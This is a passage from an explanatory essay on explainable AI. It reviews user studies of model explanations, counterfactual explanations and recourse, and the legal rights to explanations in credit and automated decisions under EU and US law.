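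The highlights often missed the detail that distinguished the right document from similar ones. In one example, only the correct article mentioned rising river levels, and SHAP did not visibly highlight that passage. The researchers then tried a method that ignored the model and highlighted similar sentences in the two documents. This worked better than both the standard explanations and the scores alone.

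### How far three analysts can settle the question

The fraud experiment had only three participants, who were all the company's specialists in this kind of fraud. A statistical analysis that allowed for differences between the three gave the same results, but the experiment still can't show how analysts elsewhere would behave or whether explanations would help beginners. With about 75 frauds in each condition, it could also have missed a modest benefit.

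The analysts went through the stages in a fixed sequence, with details first, then the score, then the explanations. Practice should have favoured the explanations over the score alone, so it can't easily account for their failure. But it does affect comparisons among the explanations, because SHAP came first and the dummy explanations came last, when the analysts may have learned to ignore that part of the screen. One analyst said in an interview that reviewing was much faster after giving up on explanations that made no sense. Another carefully checked each explanation against the order.

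The analysts also had little time with each method and, unlike at work, received no feedback on their mistakes. With more time and feedback, they might have learned when to trust the explanations. They suggested showing how accurate similar explanations had been in the past and putting all the important information in one window so they would not have to scroll.

Wang and Baiocchi (2026), in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, argue that experiments should measure how people's behaviour changes as they get used to a tool. They divide the overall effect into two parts:

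overall effect = effect on first use + change through repeated use

Suppose an alert at first helps doctors catch four more errors per hundred patients, but after a month they ignore most alerts and the benefit falls to one. A one-day trial would greatly overstate the lasting benefit. A short trial can also understate the benefit if people need time to learn when a tool is wrong. Wang and Baiocchi found that only 51 of 274 randomised trials of algorithmic assistance dealt with such changes over time.

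In the proposed design, some people have the tool throughout, others never have it, and the rest start or stop using it at different times. How well people work after they stop shows whether relying on the tool has weakened their own skills. The design needs many more participants than a company with three analysts can provide.

### Clinicians who followed a biased model

Explanations might still be useful if they helped people notice a faulty model. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Measuring the impact of AI in the diagnosis of hospitalized patients*, with doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants from hospitals in 13 American states. According to The Hospitalist, a magazine for hospital doctors, 226 participants received AI predictions with explanations and 231 received predictions alone. Each participant read descriptions of nine patients with acute respiratory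 failure and judged whether each patient had pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease.

Some of the predictions came from a standard model and others from models that the researchers had deliberately biased. With the standard model's predictions and explanations, the clinicians' accuracy rose by 4.4 percentage points compared with working without AI. That gain combines the effects of the prediction and the explanation. With the biased predictions, accuracy fell by 11.3 points, and adding explanations did not significantly reduce that drop.

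The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* notes that the explanations openly showed the biased models relying on irrelevant information, such as low bone density in patients over 80. The clinicians had this evidence and still followed the models' advice.

Saliency maps helped the COVID-19 researchers find a fault, but those researchers already suspected one and could compare many maps. A hospital should therefore have specialists look for such faults before it installs a model, rather than rely on doctors to catch them one patient at a time.

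The participants were clinicians, but they were answering a survey. They could not examine the patients or ask a colleague, and a careless answer would harm no patient. They might be more sceptical at work, or less sceptical at the end of a long shift.

### The quality of existing user studies

The fraud and clinician experiments are unusually careful. *Explainable AI Cannot Advance Without Better User Studies* (Pičulin, Petek and colleagues, 2025) examined 607 papers on explainable AI that included user studies. Most of the studies had faults, such as no baseline, no dummy explanations, no discussion of limitations, or too little detail for others to repeat them. Their participants and settings also tended to be unlike those in real use.

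These faults tend to make explanations look better than they are. If a study has no baseline in which people see only the prediction, researchers may credit the explanation with gains that came from the prediction. They also need dummy explanations to tell whether the content of the real ones mattered. A method's inventors have little incentive to add a condition that could make their result disappear.

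The number of papers is nearly five times the 128 that Suh and colleagues confirmed. This supports the suspicion that Suh's team's search missed many studies, although the two teams may have used different definitions and covered different years. The quality of the studies now looks like a more serious problem than their number.

In medical imaging too, the review that described the neurosurgeons rated only eight of the studies it covered (15.7%) as having a low risk of bias. Even some of these provide little evidence about medical decisions. One compared three kinds of explanation using 118 people who were not medical experts, and another asked 97 clinicians for their opinions but did not measure their decisions.

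### Nurse schedules and insulin doses

Experiments from 2026 had more varied results. *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling* (Rollwagen, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) tested a system that suggests changes to a hospital ward's shift plan. Sixteen hospital staff took part, 12 of them ward managers or assistant managers. Each considered six suggestions with short explanations, such as "reduction of overstaffing", and six without.

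The explanations made almost no difference to what people did. Participants accepted an average of 4.50 suggestions with explanations and 4.44 without, and were about equally confident in both cases. Eye-tracking glasses showed that the explanations did attract attention. The typical share of viewing time spent on the suggestions rose from about 19% to 24%, while the share spent on the shift plan fell from 71% to 64%.

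Rollwagen and colleagues think the explanations may have reduced the need to check the plan. The explanations may instead have distracted people from checks they should have made. The experiment can't distinguish these possibilities, because it measured how many suggestions people accepted, not whether the resulting schedules were better. With 16 participants, it could also have missed a small effect.

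The same participants often misread displays of the model's uncertainty, giving mostly wrong answers when asked on which days a forecast was least or most certain. Adding the uncertainty display to the forecast also lowered their confidence from 5.0 to 3.9 on a seven-point scale. Statements of uncertainty, which Jessica Hullman would count as explanations, therefore need testing with users as much as any other kind of explanation.

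Doctors in China had more success with explanations for insulin doses. *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes* (He, Ying and colleagues, 2026) starts from a neural network that recommends doses for hospital patients with type 2 diabetes. Its explanation method extends Shapley values to pairs of features, since the effect of one measurement can depend on another. Three specialists reviewed the explanations and pointed out those that conflicted with medical knowledge. The researchers turned these objections into mathematical constraints and repeated the process until the specialists were satisfied.

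Junior doctors chose significantly more accurate doses with the system's help, while senior doctors' accuracy hardly changed. Both groups became more confident. The system gives both a recommended dose and the reasons for it, so this result alone does not show how much the reasons contributed.

The constraints can also hide a model's mistakes. The method looks for an explanation that fits the network's outputs and satisfies the doctors' rules, and where the two conflict, the explanation fits the outputs less closely. If the pneumonia researchers had required their explanations to agree with medical knowledge, they might never have seen that their model treated asthma as protective, because the constraint would have corrected the explanation without making the model any safer.

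### Explanations trained on people's decisions

The clearest improvement came from *Calibrating LLM Explanations to Human Decisions with Reinforcement Learning*, in which Shu, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained a language model to write explanations that lead people to the right answer. Hullman, one of the researchers, had earlier complained with two colleagues that explanation methods describe models "without deep consideration" of how people will use the explanations. For this study, the team started with the decision people had to make. Volunteers on a public website read short posts from Reddit, or imitations written by GPT-5.4, and judged whether a person or an AI had written them.

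The explanations were two to six hints beginning "Look for", and they did not state an answer. For one AI-written post about starting a new job, a hint could point to the "neatly balanced" contrast between being "pumped" and "pretty nervous", which suggests AI, or to the informal, emotional tone of the same words, which suggests a person.

The training had three stages:

1. Shu and colleagues collected 21,263 decisions from 2,452 volunteers who saw hints written by leading language models. The volunteers were right 51.3% of the time, barely better than guessing.
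2. They trained a small neural network to predict, from a post and its hints, how likely people were to call the post AI-written.
3. They used this network to train another language model, Qwen 3.6, by rewarding hints that should lead people to the correct answer.

The reward was the logarithm of the predicted chance that a person would answer correctly. Raising this chance from 20% to 30% therefore increased the reward about three times as much as raising it from 70% to 80%, which strongly discouraged badly misleading hints.

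Shu and colleagues then randomly assigned 1,277 new participants to seven conditions. Those who saw only the posts were correct 50.2% of the time. Hints from the untrained Qwen model raised this to 51.2%, and hints from the fully trained model to 63.8%. The best alternative, at 55.2%, used the same training procedure with decisions simulated by a language model instead of real ones. A version trained on 18,891 human judgements of which explanation was better scored no higher, so people's preferences were again a poor guide to what would help them.

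Most of the gain came from AI-written posts. The other methods tended to point out signs of human authorship even when an AI had written the post. The researchers repeated the procedure with American political speeches, asking people to identify the speaker's party. Accuracy was 50.7% without hints and 61.7% with hints from the trained model.

These are large improvements, but no group saw only the model's answer, so the experiment did not separate the effect of the explanation from that of the answer. Qwen, playing the part of a participant, was right 76.4% of the time, so people might have done better still by following its answer. The trained hints may have worked partly by revealing that answer. For AI-written posts, 81% of the trained hints pointed to features associated with AI, compared with less than 40% for every other method. A reader could take "look for suspiciously balanced sentences"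 as the answer without learning anything about the writing. The participants were also unpaid volunteers with nothing at stake, which makes this a human-grounded evaluation.

### What the successes share

The document highlights, the insulin explanations and the "Look for" hints were each designed for a particular task. Someone matching documents needs to know what they have in common, so the researchers highlighted that. LIME and SHAP produce the same kind of attribution whatever the user has to decide, and that attribution may add nothing for a fraud analyst who can already see the order details. Amarasinghe and colleagues suspect that their model relied on much the same signals as the analysts.

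The people who benefited also had room to improve. Volunteers were close to guessing before they saw the trained hints, and junior doctors gained from the insulin system while senior doctors barely did. But room to improve was not enough, since ordinary hints hardly helped similar volunteers with similar posts. Designing for the task seems to have mattered more. However, this means researchers have to repeat much of the work for each new task, including, in Shu and colleagues' case, collecting thousands of decisions.

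None of these successes clearly shows that a faithful account of a model's reasoning helps experts do their jobs. The document highlights did not describe the model at all. The insulin explanations were made somewhat less faithful so that they would agree with doctors, and Shu and colleagues rewarded hints for leading people to correct answers, whether or not the hints matched the model's reasons. This may not matter if a team only wants better decisions, but it matters a great deal if users are also supposed to catch the model's mistakes, because an explanation designed to be convincing could make a wrong answer more convincing too. A team can test for this, as Jabbour and colleagues did, by including a model it knows to be faulty and counting how many of its mistakes people accept.

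## Explaining decisions to the people they affect

A fraud analyst who finds an explanation useless can ignore it and go back to the order details, but the customer whose order the analyst blocks sees neither the model nor the explanation. People in that position mostly want to know whether the decision was based on a mistake and what they could do to get a different one. A study meant to help them has to start from the decision and its consequences, because the best way to help may have little to do with how the model works internally.

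### What researchers miss when they study only the model

Selbst, boyd and colleagues (2019), in *Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems*, argue that researchers who try to make machine learning fair usually treat the model, its inputs and its outputs as the whole system. But fairness is a property of institutions such as courts and employers, so nobody can establish it by examining a model alone. Much of the paper also applies to explanations.

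The main example from Selbst and colleagues is a tool that estimates whether a defendant will fail to appear in court. The judge receives the estimate as a recommendation and may ignore it. Suppose the tool recommends release for 70% of black defendants and 70% of white defendants. If judges overrule that advice for 20% of the black defendants recommended for release and 10% of the white ones, they release 56% of black defendants and 63% of white defendants. The court's decisions then have a seven-point racial gap, even though the tool's recommendations have none. Similarly, explaining the tool's score would not tell a detained defendant why the judge overruled its recommendation. Selbst and colleagues use the term "framing trap" for the mistake of studying a tool without the people who act on its output. They advise researchers to include at least one social element, such as how judges respond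 to scores, in the system they study.

Selbst and colleagues describe several other traps. A tool designed for one court may not suit another where people have different concerns about fairness. Introducing a tool can also change the institution that uses it. For example, risk scores at sentencing draw attention to preventing further crimes, which is only one of at least seven recognised purposes of punishment. Researchers may also overlook the option of building nothing. Selbst and colleagues ask whether "failure to appear" is in practice a proxy for poverty. If it is, a court might achieve more by paying for defendants' transport than by explaining their risk scores.

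The remaining trap, which they call formalism, is the belief that a formula can capture everything people mean by fairness. They point out that an employer who fires someone because of race breaks the law, while firing the same person for another reason can be legal, although the outcome is identical. This is also a good argument for explanations, because if the reason for a decision can make it unlawful, the person affected needs some way to find it out.

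### What an affected person can do with an explanation

*Explainable Machine Learning for Public Policy* (Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues, 2020) draws on more than a hundred projects with government agencies and charities to list five uses for explanations. Four help the people who build, approve or operate a system. The fifth is recourse, which helps a person affected by a decision get a different one. For this use, an explanation should show the reasons for the decision, so that the person can dispute errors in the data or the model, and identify changes the person could actually make.

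Amarasinghe and colleagues use the running example of software that predicts which police officers are likely to be involved in misconduct, so that the department can offer them counselling, training or different duties. They treat the flagged officer as the affected person, who might point out an error in the records. But the people an officer might mistreat are affected too, and an explanation addressed to the officer doesn't help them. Whoever designs the explanation has to decide whose interests count. Selbst and colleagues warn that researchers tend to favour groups they already have connections with, while people subject to a technology often have little say.

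Recourse is also more complicated in public services than in lending, because places are limited. Amarasinghe and colleagues describe a mental health programme that had enough staff to reach 200 people at a time. If an agency helps the 200 people with the highest scores, whether someone gets help depends on everyone else's score, much as each Houston teacher's score depended on other teachers' pupils.

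Moreover, being selected for such a programme is the good outcome. The model used records of jail bookings and ambulance calls, so a person left off the list might learn that one more jail booking would have secured a place. That explanation could be true and might even support an appeal, but nobody should seek another jail booking to get a place.

### How a counterfactual explanation works

A counterfactual explanation describes a change in the inputs that would have changed the output. Suppose a lender uses this score, with both amounts in thousands, and approves anyone who reaches 10:

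score = income / 2 − debts

An applicant with an income of 30 and debts of 8 scores 15 − 8 = 7, so the lender refuses. With debts of 5, the score would have been 15 − 5 = 10. With an income of 36, it would have been 18 − 8 = 10. Smaller changes to both would also have worked, such as an income of 32 and debts of 6.

Software usually looks for the smallest change that succeeds:

minimise the size of the change, provided that the new score is at least 10

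The answer depends on how the software measures the size of a change. If it can change only one input and counts a thousand of debt the same as a thousand of income, it will suggest cutting debts by 3 instead of raising income by 6. If it can change both and measures straight-line distance, it will suggest an income of 31.2 and debts of 5.6. Neither calculation accounts for what this applicant would find easiest. Someone about to be promoted might prefer to wait for the higher income.

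The software needs only the model's outputs, so the method works on a black box. Unlike LIME and SHAP, it doesn't have to divide credit for an output among the inputs. Two counterfactuals can also show how the formula weighs one input against another, in this example that 1,000 of debt counts as much as 2,000 of income.

Whether a counterfactual helps someone find an error depends on the wording. Suppose the applicant owes 5, but the lender's records show 8. "You would have qualified with debts of 5" would alert the applicant to the mistake. "Reduce your debts by 3" might lead the applicant to pay off debt unnecessarily, because it does not reveal the figure the lender used.

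### When following the advice does not work

Some counterfactuals are impossible to follow. Amarasinghe and colleagues contrast reducing one's debts with reducing one's age by ten years. It is easy to program software to exclude age, but harder to determine what is realistic for a particular person. For the applicant above, raising income from 30 to 36 requires a 20% pay rise, and paying off 3 would take a tenth of a year's income.

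Changing one input can also change another. If the applicant borrows 4 for a training course that raises their income to 36, their debts rise to 12 and their score falls to 18 − 12 = 6. The applicant reaches the suggested income but is further from a loan than before. The counterfactual was correct about the formula, but it held only if debts stayed at 8.

The lender may also retrain the model before the applicant returns. Amarasinghe and colleagues point out that the conditions behind public policy data keep changing, and the same is true of lending. Suppose that after a recession the lender's new formula counts income at 0.4 instead of 0.5:

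| Applicant's position | Score under the old formula | Score under the new formula |
|---|---|---|
| Income 30, debts 8 (no change) | 7 | 4 |
| Income 30, debts cut to 5 | 10 | 7 |
| Income raised to 36, debts 8 | 10 | 6.4 |
| Income 30, debts cut to 2 | 13 | 10 |

An applicant who followed either piece of advice would be refused again. The lender could have built in a margin by advising the applicant to reduce their debts to 2, which would satisfy both formulas, but the applicant would have had to pay off twice as much. A lender could also change its policy and promise to honour its advice for a year, which would shift the risk from the applicant to the lender without requiring a new explanation method.

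Advising applicants on how to improve their scores can make it necessary to retrain the model. If applicants learn that debts matter and move them into a relative's name, their scores improve but their ability to repay does not. Recorded debts then become a worse predictor of default, which gives the lender a reason to change the model. That change would also hurt honest applicants who spent a year paying off their loans.

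### Whether counterfactuals help people

Researchers have proposed many ways to generate counterfactuals, but only 7% of the papers that propose one include any evaluation with users, according to a count cited in *Improving Understanding and Trust in AI* (Röber, Goedhart and colleagues, 2026). In the paper's own experiment, 236 people estimated house prices online with the help of a model. Everyone first saw the model's predictions. One group got no explanation, and the other three each got one type: feature attributions, ordinary counterfactuals or interval counterfactuals, which give a range of values instead of a single one. For the loan applicant, an interval might be "debts anywhere between 0 and 5".

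Only the people who saw intervals estimated prices significantly better than those without explanations. In a later part of the experiment, they also let the model decide more often, which was usually sensible because its errors tended to be smaller than the participants'. But this second effect disappeared when the researchers hid three of the ten facts about each house. No kind of explanation made people significantly better at predicting what the model would do.

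There were no statistically significant differences between the three kinds of explanation, so the results do not establish the claim in the paper's summary that intervals are clearly superior to the others. Ordinary counterfactuals may also help, since their advantage over no explanation narrowly missed statistical significance.

The experiment is a human-grounded evaluation whose participants were not contesting decisions about themselves, so its measure of trust would be a poor guide to helping people who are contesting one. A refused applicant whose records contain an error needs to distrust the model's output, and an explanation that increased reliance on the model could make them less likely to complain. The result with hidden facts is also worrying, because people affected by a decision often do not know everything that went into it.

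### A refused telephone contract

The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025) concerns an Austrian customer, CK, who was refused a mobile phone contract costing €10 a month. The phone company had relied on an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. CK contested the decision by complaining to the data protection authority, which ordered Dun & Bradstreet to explain the logic of the assessment. Dun & Bradstreet argued that its method was a trade secret.

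In 2019 an Austrian court ruled that the company had not explained enough. The company had given CK a score and told her that certain social and demographic data had received "equal weighting". The Vienna court that later had to enforce the ruling saw clear signs that even this was untrue, because the information the company had given CK suggested that her credit was very good. The assessment behind the refusal had rated her unable to afford €10 a month.

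An expert appointed by the Vienna court said CK should receive information including her data, the formula, the value assigned to her for each factor, and the ranges within which different data received the same value. The expert also wanted the company to provide a list of scores calculated by the same rule over the six months before and after hers, so that she could check this information. The Vienna court then asked the Court of Justice how much of this the company had to disclose under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law.

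In February 2025 the Court of Justice ruled that people subject to a fully automated decision have a right to an explanation of the "procedure and principles actually applied" to their data, so that they can express their views and contest the decision. The explanation must be concise and easy to understand, so neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step is enough by itself. Companies must provide an explanation even when the system is complex.

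The Court suggested that it could be enough to tell people how far a change in their data would have changed the result, which is essentially a counterfactual explanation. It also ruled that a company can't refuse just by citing a trade secret, but must show the disputed information to the authority or court, which decides how much the person may see. The Court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), notes that the national court still has to decide the underlying dispute.

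An interpretable model can meet this standard easily, because the lender could describe the formula in one sentence and show the applicant the two figures it used. For a black box, a counterfactual would provide part of what the Court requires, but the applicant must also be able to understand which of their data the lender used. "You would have qualified with debts of 5" does not show that income also counted, so the lender would need to add a list of inputs. An attribution from LIME or SHAP is riskier, because the law requires the lender to explain the principles it actually applied, and an attribution may not be faithful to the model.

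CK had a more basic problem. She was refused because of a bad rating, but the explanation she later received described a good one. Researchers could expose this contradiction without a better explanation method, but someone needed the power to make the company account for it.

### The right in the EU's AI Act

The GDPR's right to an explanation covers decisions based solely on automated processing that have legal or similarly serious effects. It may not help someone denied a loan by an officer who considered an automated score along with other evidence. Article 86 of the EU's AI Act fills part of this gap. According to Agent Liability EU's *EU AI Act Article 86*, a guide for companies, the article applies to decisions based on an AI system's output even when a person is involved. It entitles people to a clear explanation of the system's role in the decision and the decision's main elements.

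It is uncertain how much people can use this right yet. The Act's general application date was 2 August 2026, which the July 2026 amendment left unchanged, according to the *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) from the think tank Future of Privacy Forum. The amendment, the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), did not change Article 86 either, so on a literal reading the right already applies. But Article 86 covers only certain systems that the Act classifies as high-risk, and the amendment postponed the rules for classifying these systems, along with most of the duties attached to them, until 2 December 2027. The delay affects uses such as credit assessment and employment, according to a summary on the legal news site Mondaq. A company could therefore argue that no system falls under Article 86 until December 2027.

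The amended Act applies to high-risk systems already in use before that date only if their design later changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. Read literally, these rules would let a private lender keep using an old credit model without having to explain its decisions under Article 86, although the GDPR would still cover fully automated refusals.

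Interpretability methods can supply only part of what Article 86 requires. To describe a system's role, an organisation needs to know what its staff did with the output, which it can learn from its own records. If caseworkers accept 98% of a model's recommendations within a few seconds, the model has a different role from one that they regularly overrule, even if the two models are identical. Explaining the main elements of a decision is harder when they include a neural network's output, because any explanation of that output has to be checked for faithfulness.

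### Reasons for refusing credit in the United States

American lenders must give the principal reasons when they refuse credit. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau states in its official interpretation of the rules that these reasons must accurately describe the factors the lender considered or scored. A lender can't just tick the nearest reason on a standard form. If it looks only at references from banks, it must write "insufficient bank references", not "insufficient credit references". *Adverse Action... What's the Reason?*, from the trade association America's Credit Unions, quotes the rule that failing to reach the required score is not a sufficient reason either.

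But the lender does not have to explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant. It may write "length of residence" instead of "too short a period of residence". The CFPB also considers listing more than four reasons unlikely to be helpful.

These notices are more useful for finding errors than for recourse, as the loan example shows. One way to rank the reasons is to compare the applicant with the average approved borrower. If that borrower has an income of 40 and debts of 6, giving a score of 14, the applicant is seven points short, five because of lower income and two because of higher debts. The notice would put income first, even though the smallest single change that would have secured the loan was to the debts. It would not have to include the size of the change needed.

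A lender with an interpretable model can calculate accurate reasons for a decision by arithmetic. With a black box, the reasons may change depending on the attribution method or comparison group used. Software can always produce four reasons, but without a faithfulness check the lender can't be confident that they meet the legal standard.

In 2022 the CFPB published guidance on credit refusals based on complex algorithms. Its central point, as quoted by the law firm Krieg DeVault, was that a lender can't justify breaking the rules on the grounds that its technology is "too complicated or opaque to understand". The CFPB withdrew this guidance and dozens of other documents on 12 May 2025, according to its list of *Withdrawn Guidance*. The National Consumer Law Center's summary, *Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements, and Advisory Opinions; Withdrawal* (2025), notes that the CFPB did not question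 the content of any of them. Lenders must still give accurate reasons, because that duty comes from the underlying law and regulation.

### How an explanation can excuse an unfair system

A true explanation can distract people from an injustice. Suppose the lender subtracts three points from residents of one district. A resident with an income of 30 and debts of 5 scores 15 − 5 − 3 = 7. The lender could truthfully tell this person that debts of 2 would have been enough. An applicant with the same finances in another district would have scored 10 and got the loan. The explanation is faithful to the model and offers the resident a way to succeed, but it attributes the rejection to the resident's debts and omits the district penalty.

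An American notice might expose this, because residence would be one of the principal reasons. But a model can also penalise something common in the district, such as working for a particular employer. Each notice would then contain an accurate reason, but no applicant could see the pattern. To find it, someone would have to compare approval rates across districts, as Karvonen and Marks compared interview rates in the hiring study.

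American regulators have recently moved away from such comparisons. Bloomberg Government's *US Fair Lending Enforcement Curbed Under Trump CFPB's Final Rule* (2026) reported in April that the CFPB would stop using statistical analysis of disparate impact to enforce the main law against credit discrimination. Disparate impact occurs when a policy disadvantages a group without openly targeting it. The rule took effect on 21 July 2026, according to *CFPB Finalizes Major Regulation B Overhaul* (2026), by the law firm Husch Blackwell. Refused applicants still receive reasons, but the regulator no longer uses the kind of evidence that could reveal an unfair pattern behind them.

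Explanations may also lead the people who operate a system to trust it more than they should. In their paper on the fraud experiment, Amarasinghe and colleagues cite a finding by Lakkaraju and Bastani that explanations can manipulate users into trusting biased models. Selbst and colleagues describe a related danger called rhetorical closure, in which people declare a problem solved, sometimes after redefining it to fit the solution they already have. They worry about designers who assume that a system is fair because it contains a mathematical definition of fairness. An organisation could make the same mistake by redefining accountability as sending every refused applicant a list of reasons.

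These are good reasons not to treat explanations as proof of fairness, but they don't justify withholding explanations. CK could take her case to court partly because the information she received contradicted the refusal. Without any explanation, she would have had less to challenge. The excuse works best when nobody checks whether explanations are true or compares results between groups, and complaints go to someone who can't change the decision.

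### Why a social starting point is not enough

Research motivated by a serious injustice can still fail to help anyone. Selbst and colleagues make a persuasive case for studying the institution along with the model, but they don't test whether systems designed that way treat people better. Their advice also doesn't make clear how much context is enough, since there is always more to include. They acknowledge that designing for every social circumstance is impossible.

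Starting from a social problem led Amarasinghe and colleagues to a better experiment, but not to better explanations. In 2020 they judged that nobody had properly validated existing methods with users for any of the five uses they considered. Several of them later ran the more realistic fraud experiment, in which explanations brought no measurable benefit.

To find out whether counterfactuals help refused applicants, researchers could work with a lender and randomly assign applicants to receive the standard reasons or the reasons plus a counterfactual. A third group could receive both, plus a promise that the lender would honour the advice for a year. The researchers would count how many people corrected an error in their records and how many obtained a loan within that year. They would also have to track repayment, because loans that applicants can't repay would not help them. Asking applicants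 whether the letter was clear would not show whether it helped, since the fraud analysts became more confident without making better decisions.

The experiment should include a group that gets the standard reasons and the telephone number of an employee who can correct records and reconsider refusals. If that group did best, the lender would learn that its applicants needed a person to talk to more than they needed a better explanation.
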